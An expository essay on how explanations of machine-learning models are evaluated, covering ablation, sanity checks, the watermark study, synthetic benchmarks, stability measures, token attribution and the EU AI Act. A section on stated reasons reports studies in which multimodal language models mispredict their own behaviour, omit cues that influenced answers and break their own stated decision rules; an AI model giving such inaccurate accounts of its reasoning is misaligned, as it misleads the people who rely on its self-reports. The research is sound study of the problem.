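Researchers test a classifier by comparing its predictions with the right answers. They have no such answers for a real model's relevance scores, because the right scores depend on how relevance is defined, and often also on facts about the model that the scores were supposed to reveal. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the true explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" for real data, since a network may rely on shortcuts that people would never think of.

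Researchers have therefore invented many substitutes. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics. They also cite several studies that tested the metrics and found many popular ones unreliable. Each substitute depends on an assumption about what relevance is, and that assumption usually favours one definition over the others.

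### Human judgement

The simplest test is to ask people whether an explanation looks right. Experts can mark the relevant parts of an input in advance, or rate the explanation afterwards. Either way, a correct explanation scores poorly if the model relies on something absurd, such as the snow in photos of wolves. Haufe and colleagues add that experts can be wrong, since a network may use patterns that nobody has discovered yet, and experts may believe in signs that are worthless.

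A better design measures whether explanations help people do their work. It compares people who see the model's predictions and explanations with people who see only the predictions, with people working without the model, and with the model alone. Haufe and colleagues warn that even a practical benefit wouldn't prove an explanation correct, because users may adapt their judgement to wrong explanations they saw earlier. If doctors make fewer mistakes with the explanations, a hospital has a good reason to use them, but it can't conclude that the model relies on the highlighted features.

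### Deleting the top features

An ablation test evaluates relevance scores without human judges. It deletes the features with the highest scores and measures how much the model's performance falls. A larger fall is supposed to indicate a better explanation.

Deleting a feature means replacing it with another value, which can create an off-distribution input. For the earlier models f = x2 + c(x1 − x2), replacing x1 with 0 at (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. The output changes from 1 to −9 if c = 10 and stays at 1 if c = 0. Similarly, if covering part of a photograph with a black square lowers a network's score, the network may be responding to the square's edges rather than to the loss of what was underneath.

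Ablation also rewards giving credit to suppressors, even without strange inputs. In the earlier noisy example, X1 is the outcome Y (+1 or −1) plus noise, and X2 is pure noise that helps the model clean up X1. Now add a weak but genuine clue, X3 = Y + E, where E is independent, normally distributed noise with variance 4. Someone who knew only X3 could guess Y correctly 69% of the time, while X2 alone is useless. The best model is

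f = (X1 − 0.8X2)/0.36 + X3/4,

and it is right 96% of the time. The table shows what happens when we delete one feature by setting it to its average of zero, and what happens when we train the best possible model without it.

| Feature deleted | Accuracy of the same model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96% | 96% |
| X3, the weak clue | 95% | 95% |
| X2, the suppressor | 86% | 87% |

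So an ablation test gives a higher score to an explanation that ranks the noise above the clue. That ranking is useful to an engineer checking the model, but not to a biologist. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these tests share the faults of the methods they are meant to assess. They also cite work showing that developers can make their own method look best by choosing which version of the test to use.

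### Deleting and retraining

In 2019, Sara Hooker and others proposed a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). It deletes the top-ranked features from both the training and test data, then trains a new model, so that the altered test inputs resemble the data the model was trained on. This doesn't help with suppressors, as the last column of the table shows.

Retraining also means that the test no longer evaluates the original model. As with leave-one-out importance, deleting a column does not reduce performance after retraining if the data include a copy of it. An explanation that correctly identified the column the original model uses would then appear to have identified a useless one.

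With images, the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. Suppose an explanation method correctly finds the ears in pictures of cats and dogs, and the ears are then painted over. If the painted patches are pointed for cats and floppy for dogs, the retrained network can tell the classes apart by the patches. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the correct explanation gets a low score.

### Randomising the model's weights

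Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more modest test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the learned weights are erased. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after.

The plain gradient changed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to highlight regions of the image. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, did not change. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

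In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training data and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. A map for a brain scan that stays the same when the training diagnoses are assigned at random can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. In this test, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

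The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when the researchers included the scores' signs, the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost immediately. This happens because the black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, while bright pixels tend to get large scores. Random weights therefore scramble the slopes but leave the picture's outline in the map.

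Later work weakened these conclusions. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map could then change just because it had become noisier.

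A method meant for finding errors in a model still has a serious fault if it fails the test on a suitable task. But passing shows very little, because a program that used the network's weights to generate random numbers and presented them as relevance scores would pass easily.

### The watermark study

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and others examined the classifier in the watermark case mentioned at the start, which distinguished horses from cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units in each layer. The resulting relevance map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. The case became a standard example of how explanations can reveal that a model has learned a shortcut.

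Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe ask in *Feature salience* whether the watermark would have shown up anyway. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the uneven version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

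The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks trained on the uneven version reached 0.92 on new pictures of the same kind but only 0.79 on balanced ones, so they had learned to use the watermark. The networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of picture.

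The researchers then explained each network's predictions for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They used five attribution methods and, for comparison, an edge filter. For each map they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture. There were several hypotheses about what would make this ratio high:

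- If importance reflects information about the class, the ratio should be highest for networks trained on the uneven version.
- If it also reflects suppression, it should be nearly as high for the balanced version, where a network may learn to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath.
- If it reflects novelty, it should be highest for networks that had never seen a watermark.
- If it reflects salience, meaning how much something stands out in the picture, it should be high whenever the test picture has a watermark, regardless of the training.

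A fifth possibility was that the cause was something else, or a mixture. These are the average ratios for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Uneven training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
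| Edge filter (uses no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, all the ratios for the same pictures were between 0.99 and 1.24. Depending on the method, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (measured by R²). Whether the network came from the uneven or the balanced version explained at most 3%. Someone who saw a bright watermark on one of these maps could therefore conclude almost nothing about whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs.

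The researchers attribute the results mainly to salience. But the 3% figure excludes the networks that had never seen a watermark. Including them, training explained 8% to 31% of the variation, because the watermark's importance was highest in these networks. Novelty therefore seems to matter too, and the researchers accept that neither novelty nor information about the class can be ruled out completely.

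### Brightness and the black baseline

The researchers repeated the experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained on images with watermarks. Deconvolution still gave the area more importance, which suggests that this method responds to edges.

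A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole pictures. In the uneven version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the uneven version fell from an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures, so they relied heavily on lightness. But four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, however the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in altered pictures only when the network had been trained on the uneven version, which is the desired result.

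Much of this follows from how some of the methods work. For a weighted sum with a baseline of zero, a watermark that raises a pixel from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the size of its Integrated Gradients score, whatever the model learned. If the encoding is reversed, the same pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.2 and its score shrinks to a third. Gradient SHAP also used a zero baseline, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that LRP-ε is equivalent to the gradient multiplied by the input in some simple networks. These methods explained the difference between the picture and an all-zero image, but the user wanted to know what difference the watermark made.

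A better baseline for that question would be the same picture without the watermark. By completeness, the Integrated Gradients scores would then add up to the change in output that the watermark caused. But running the network on both pictures gives this change without any attribution method.

The study doesn't report that change for each network, which makes the ratios harder to judge. Networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced pictures, so the watermark did affect their outputs. Some importance was therefore justified if "relevant" means that the output depends on a feature. But these networks fell far less than those trained on the uneven version, yet gave the watermark more importance. That is hard to defend under any definition a person looking for shortcuts would choose.

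The researchers also dropped the signs of the scores before averaging. Adebayo and colleagues had found that randomizing a network's weights mainly changed the signs of its Integrated Gradients scores, so signed scores might have separated the uneven from the balanced networks better. The study also used only one type of network and the methods' default settings. It didn't control the information in the animals themselves, which may have received even more importance than the watermark. No other group seems to have published a replication or a rebuttal. The result is still strong evidence against the usual argument from the horse classifier, because the maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

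### Benchmarks with known answers

If researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features carry information about the outcome. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, did this with the noisy images of T and L shapes described earlier. The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) does it for time series by inserting an informative feature into a background signal and recording its position. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*.

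In that last benchmark, the background is unrelated to the class, so the paper counts any importance given to it as "definitely an error". This is right if relevance means association with the outcome. But a network might use the background to work out what lies beneath a shape, and then its output would depend on the background. The benchmark has a known answer only because the researchers have chosen a definition of relevance. *Feature salience* raises another problem. An inserted object often stands out, so a method that highlights anything conspicuous would do well on such a benchmark. The paper therefore calls for benchmarks in which the informative features blend in.

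Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the truth about the data from the truth about the model, and aim for the second. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with interchangeable beaks, wings and other parts. A part's true importance is the change in the network's output when that part is removed. Because the training data include birds with missing parts, removing one doesn't create an unfamiliar input. They extend the idea to silhouettes, to time series made from the birds' outlines, and to tables. Their time-series model predicts rather poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is 1 at best) of 0.63, but this doesn't undermine the test, because even a poor model's response to a missing wing can be measured. They tested nine popular methods and report significant limitations.

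However, this benchmark also builds in a definition. At (1, 1), removing either of the fire alarm's detectors changes nothing, so the "true" importance of both would be zero, and the score of ½ that Integrated Gradients gives each would count as a mistake. The problem is sharper in their tables, where each of three features takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the model learns to answer yes when

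0.5 sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 sin(πx3/2) > 0.6.

The benchmark defines a feature's importance as the change in output when that feature drops by one step. At (1, 1, 1) the sum is 0.875, and lowering any feature by one step, to 0.99, barely changes it. For a model that follows the rule closely, all three features would therefore have almost zero importance. Yet x1 is necessary for the answer, since the sum can't exceed 0.375 without it. A method that gave x1 most of the credit would not match the benchmark, even if it made no error, because it measures something else.

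*AGOP-IxG* (2026), which includes another benchmark for tabular data, found that no method was best in all settings. It recommends that software show users each method's measured accuracy instead of choosing one method by convention. This advice is sensible if the software also states which definition of relevance the accuracy refers to.

### Whitening the data

Researchers can also use benchmarks with known answers to test remedies. Clark and colleagues tried five whitening transformations. The three that worked best (sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation) all treat the pixels alike. Cholesky whitening, which leaves the first pixel unchanged and adjusts each later pixel for those before it, did less well. So did partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part of it that the others can't predict.

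The noisy example with only X1 and X2 shows what whitening does to a suppressor. Sphering produces two uncorrelated features with the same variance, which are approximately

Z1 = 0.80X1 − 0.30X2 and Z2 = −0.30X1 + 1.18X2.

The best model's weights on Z1 and Z2 are in the ratio 0.80 to −0.30, so the second feature's weight is about 37% of the first's in size. Before whitening, it was 57%, if we rescale X1 and X2 to the same variance. The second feature still gets some credit, and it now deserves some, because whitening has mixed a little of X1 into the suppressor, and Z2 has a correlation of −0.30 with Y. This satisfies the statistical association property, but only for the new features. A user who reads the score of Z2 as the score of X2 would still be giving credit to noise.

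### Measuring stability

Another approach leaves correctness aside and measures whether explanations stay the same when they should. Sengupta and colleagues propose an Explanation Reliability Index, defined as

1 / (1 + Δ),

where Δ is the average distance between an explanation and the explanation after a small change. The change can be noise in the input, a redundant feature, a slightly different version of the model, a shift in the data, or the next moment in a time series. An index of 1 means that nothing moved.

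For a network that classified small images, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 under noise, 0.99 between versions of the model and 0.81 with redundant features. On recordings of brain activity, its Δ under noise was 0.997, which gives an index of only 0.50. The distance depends on the scale of the scores unless they are standardised, so dividing every score by 100 would make any method look very reliable without changing the order of the features.

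Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation gets a perfect index for stability over time if it never changes. To compare a constant explanation with the gradient multiplied by the input, they trained a simple model on the features each ranked highest. The gradient's features explained 87% of the variation in the outcome, but its stability index was 0.21. The constant explanation's features explained none of the variation, yet its index was 1. Stability can even be undesirable, since advice to borrowers sometimes has to change abruptly to work.

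Some of the published values are odd. MCIR comes out best, but its Δ is zero by construction, so its perfect index is no evidence of how it behaves in practice. One Δ for SHAP is −0.29, although Δ is a distance and can't be negative. On the brain recordings, randomly generated explanations were more reliable by this measure than Integrated Gradients, with a Δ over time of 0.004 against 0.024.

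## What a precise definition leaves undecided

If everyone agreed on one definition and a program could compute it exactly, researchers would no longer need indirect tests like these. But users would still have to decide what counts as a feature, and they could still draw conclusions that a correct score doesn't support.

### The choice of unit

Suppose a harbour alarm rings when a ship's bearing from a sensor is between 30° and 60°, measured clockwise from north. A ship half a kilometre north and half a kilometre east of the sensor has a bearing of 45°, so it sets off the alarm. We define the relevant features as the smallest set that, when held fixed, keeps the alarm ringing with a probability of at least 0.95. Suppose first that the features are the two map coordinates. If we fix one and draw the other uniformly from −1 to 1 kilometres, the alarm rings with a probability of 0.29, so both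 coordinates are relevant. If the features are instead bearing and distance, fixing the bearing is enough, and distance is irrelevant.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, use a similar example to argue that some ways of describing an input give more meaningful explanations than others. CartoonX, their wavelet version of rate-distortion explanation, describes an image as a sum of components of different sizes, positions and directions rather than as a grid of pixels. It chooses a mask the same way the pixel version does, but each mask value applies to a wavelet component, and the noise is typical of components of that size. It then applies the mask to a greyscale version of the image and turns the result back into a picture.

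A few large components can represent a smooth area, but a sharp edge takes many small ones. Because the mask has to stay small, it tends to keep edges only where the classifier's output depends on them.

In their rate-distortion overview, Kolek and colleagues compared pixel and wavelet masks on images that a network had classified correctly. For a snail, the pixel mask marked the inner shell and part of the head, while the wavelet mask kept the shell without the head. For a duck, the wavelet mask kept the water, whose relevance was hard to see in the pixel mask.

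On 100 random photographs, CartoonX needed fewer components than other methods to bring the network's output close to its original value. But wavelets already encode natural images compactly, as Kolek and colleagues point out, so a small number of them captures more of the picture than the same number of pixels. The result therefore doesn't show that wavelets are the right unit for describing what a classifier responds to. If the best unit were the one that needed the fewest components, it would be the model's output itself. We could describe every input by f(x) and whatever else we need to reconstruct it, and keeping f(x) fixed would then always preserve the prediction. Günther and colleagues use f(x) as an example of an "explanation" that is perfectly faithful but useless.

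Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, 2022) found that CartoonX left blurry areas that were hard to interpret. Their version, ShearletX, uses shearlets, elongated components that can follow an edge at many angles, and penalises anything left in the picture that the classifier doesn't need. Masks can also cut a shape out of a plain area and so trigger a label that nothing in the original picture would have triggered. The researchers proved that, for idealised images with unlimited resolution, masking shearlets never creates an edge that the original lacks. This is a good reason to prefer shearlets to unrestricted pixel masks, but a user may still want an explanation in terms of whole objects.

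With sound, the units can be as coarse as the magnitudes of all the frequencies and their phases, which describe how the waves line up. Kolek and colleagues asked which of the two a classifier of musical instruments relied on. On a scale from 0 to 1, guitars scored 0 for magnitude and 0.999 for phase, while strings scored 1 for magnitude and 0 for phase. These scores can't show which frequencies mattered. A finer mask on one guitar recording pointed to those between 30 and 60 hertz.

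The choice of unit can even reverse a score's sign. Suppose a model rates the review "bad" at −1, "not bad" at +0.5, and both "not" and an empty text at 0. With words as the features, the Shapley formula gives "not" +0.75 and "bad" −0.25. With the phrase as one feature, "not bad" gets +0.5, and no feature has a negative score. Concepts such as "sarcastic" are even harder to use as units, because they aren't components of the input and detecting them requires a second model.

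### From one input to the next

A correct statement about one input can be wrong for an input that looks the same. The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope is 11 at x = 0 and about −9 at x = 0.00314. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative, in their sense, for linear functions with small wiggles of this kind.

The range of inputs a counterfactual explanation covers depends on how the program found it. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000, and £45,000 is the nearest income that would change the decision. Then the bank would also refuse anyone who differs from her only in income, and by less than £15,000. But Günther and colleagues note that in practice, programs only search for some nearby input with a different output. If £45,000 came from such a search, the bank might also accept £38,000.

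Some explanations specify which cases they cover and how reliably they hold. An anchor is a rule such as "income above £40,000 and no missed payments", together with its precision, the proportion of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision. Günther and colleagues prove that anchors are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, though they are informative for shallow trees. A rule with 95% precision allows exceptions in 5% of its region, and in a deep enough tree, those exceptions can lie around any chosen cases. This is a severe standard, since a random applicant who satisfies the rule still has a 95% chance of the same decision, but an applicant can't learn from the rule whether she is one of the exceptions.

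### Different computations with the same relevance scores

Suppose two programs add three-digit numbers. One adds digit by digit and carries, while the other looks up each sum in a table with a million entries. They compute the same function f, so any definition based only on f and the data gives the digits the same relevance in both. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" presents this as an advantage of Integrated Gradients. But an engineer who wants to extend her program to four-digit numbers needs to know which one she has, because the first needs only a small change and the second needs a table a hundred times larger.

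Researchers who study internal representations try to answer this kind of question for neural networks. They record the activity of units inside a network, look for intermediate quantities such as the carried digit, and alter them to see whether the output changes as expected. Kutyniok lists seven main open problems in the mathematics of AI, and one of them is which features of data deep networks learn.

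The two questions are easy to confuse. In the first CartoonX paper, a network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". The dog looks like a baby in the explanation, and Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network may associate diapers with babies and babies with the man's pose. The explanation is good evidence that the parts of the image it shows are enough to produce the label. The idea that something inside the network represents a baby is still a guess, which could be confirmed only by examining the network's internals.

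### Tokens and long answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and generates an answer one token at a time. If we treat the tokens of a prompt as features, all the earlier definitions apply in principle, but the choices they require become harder.

Tokens depend on each other more than the columns of a typical table do. Deleting "not" from "The patient does not have a fever" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. If "have" is deleted instead, the output may change because of the bad grammar. Filling the gap with a likely word avoids odd text but can hide a token's influence. For example, the most likely word to fill the gap in "the United ___ of America" is "States", so the output wouldn't change and the token would seem irrelevant.

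Attribution also needs a number to explain, and a long answer isn't a number. One option is the logarithm of the answer's probability, which is a sum over its tokens y1, y2, and so on:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σt log P(yt | prompt, y1, …, yt−1).

The probability of each token in a model's answer depends on the answer's earlier tokens as well as on the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the model answers, "Paris, which lies on the Seine." If we change "France" to "Italy" but keep "Paris, which lies on the" fixed, "Seine" probably remains likely, because it follows "Paris". If we let the model write a new answer, it will probably name Rome and a different river. So "France" has little influence on "Seine" when the earlier tokens are fixed, but a large influence when the model writes a new answer. With new answers, we also need a rule for when two differently worded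 answers count as the same.

### Stated reasons and measured influence

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can state reasons for its answer. These reasons are more output from the same model, so they may be wrong, but researchers can test them by changing the input. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim tested ten models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026). They removed or restored a whole input at a time, so they did not have to choose which words or image regions to delete.

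In one test, a model received only one of two inputs. It gave an answer, predicted the answer it would give with both inputs, and stated whether the input it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied both inputs and checked whether the answer changed.

| Task | The two inputs | Answers that changed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a film's genres | plot summary and poster | 70.1% |
| Finding the maximum flow through a network | the same problem as text and as a picture | 34.4% |
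| Answering questions about a driving scene | two sets of three camera views | 28.7% |
| Deciding whether a mathematical function is even or odd | the same problem as text and as a picture | 7.4% |

The models predicted far fewer changes than occurred. The median predicted rate was at most 9.6% on every task and zero on both tasks that gave the same problem in two forms. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and condition, more answers changed than the model had predicted, and in the other two none changed. Models rarely stated that their input was insufficient, but they were often right when they did.

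In a second test, the models received both inputs and stated what they would have answered from each one alone. For films, these statements implied that the plot summary would have produced the same answer and the poster would not in 48.8% of cases. When Javadov and colleagues ran the models on each input separately, this happened in only 25.5% of cases. On the driving questions, the statements understated how often either set of views alone would have produced the same answer, implying 41.3% of cases when the actual figure was 59.3%.

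Some of the gap in the first test comes from how the researchers measured it. An answer about a film counted as changed if the model added or dropped a single genre. The prompt also described repeating the current answer as normal when the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this hint for two of the models, the median predicted rate of change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. They tried four alternative wordings. More answers changed than predicted in 52 of 64 combinations, and fewer in 4. So the tendency to predict too few changes seems real, but its size depends heavily on the wording.

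Javadov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Parcalabescu and Frank that used attribution more directly. It used Shapley values to measure how much text and images each contributed to the outputs of models that take both. Text contributed more than images on every task, but images contributed more to the models' explanations than to their answers.

Other studies that Javadov and colleagues cite have mixed results. Chen and others found in 2025 that models can fail to mention cues that clearly affected their answers. In 2026, Nemitz and others asked models to state a decision rule and found that the models systematically broke it. But Mayne and others found in the same year that a model's explanations do help predict its answers to related inputs. A stated reason is therefore a useful hypothesis, which one can test by changing the input it mentions. A reason that passes this test still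 describes only the model's behaviour, and Javadov and colleagues make no claim about internal computation.

### Explanations between parties with opposed interests

A developer looking for a bug can try several definitions of relevance and use whichever helps. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this situation cooperative, because the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing. Another of its examples is a company developing a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who use it. The situation is adversarial when a bank has to explain a refusal to an applicant who may use the explanation to challenge the decision.

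Two sides that are cooperating both want to resolve disagreements between explanation methods. But when a bank and an applicant have opposing interests, the bank is free to choose the method and has little reason to pick the explanation that would help the applicant most. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same model's prediction for one person in a census dataset. One version of SHAP gave the first of twelve features a large score, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. The applicant can't show that the bank's choice is wrong, because each result may be correct under its own definition.

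An applicant refused by a bank also has little chance to learn whether to trust its explanations, because she may get only one. People come to trust an expert whose explanations repeatedly prove right, and an expert who expects to be consulted again has a reason to be accurate.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial situations. They think testing the decisions themselves is usually better, and that anyone unwilling to leave the bank any discretion should forbid black-box models. Their conclusion seems right for attributions but is too strong for claims that can be checked. If the bank tells an applicant that it would have accepted her with an income of £45,000 and everything else unchanged, a regulator who can query the model can check this, whatever the bank's motives. The two situations also overlap, since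 the company that makes the skin-cancer tool wants accurate diagnoses but also wants to sell its product.

A complicated model stays complicated even when the developer and the person receiving the explanation share the same interests. In a blog post about von Luxburg's talk at a 2023 machine-learning conference, Jessica Hullman describes a result that if a model is a sum of functions that each use at most n features, it can be recovered by an extension of Shapley values that also scores groups of up to n features. With 30 features and groups of up to three, the extension produces 4,525 scores. Ordinary SHAP compresses these into 30, losing the same information whatever the developer's intentions.

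### What the EU's AI Act requires

A legal duty to explain limits the bank's choice only if the law specifies what an explanation must contain. The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most software for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. Both articles concern the bank's staff rather than its customers.

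The draft that Bordt and colleagues examined in 2022 contained no general duty to explain. Article 86 of the adopted text added an individual right to an explanation. A person has this right when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects her, and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

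The Act as adopted doesn't define the relevance or importance of an input or prescribe a method for measuring either, so a bank could describe the main elements of the same decision in several ways. Alice had 90 of the 100 points she needed for a mortgage. Her credit score supplied 60 of them, which makes it the main element if we measure contributions from zero. Her income, credit score and education all qualify if we ask which features could have changed the decision by themselves. Only income qualifies if we ask what she can realistically change, assuming her options are the ones described earlier.

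The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of the European Parliament and Council of the EU dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. Credit scoring is normally a stand-alone system, so the duties under Articles 13 and 14 would apply to it from December 2027. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter of the Act, so it need not start on the same day.
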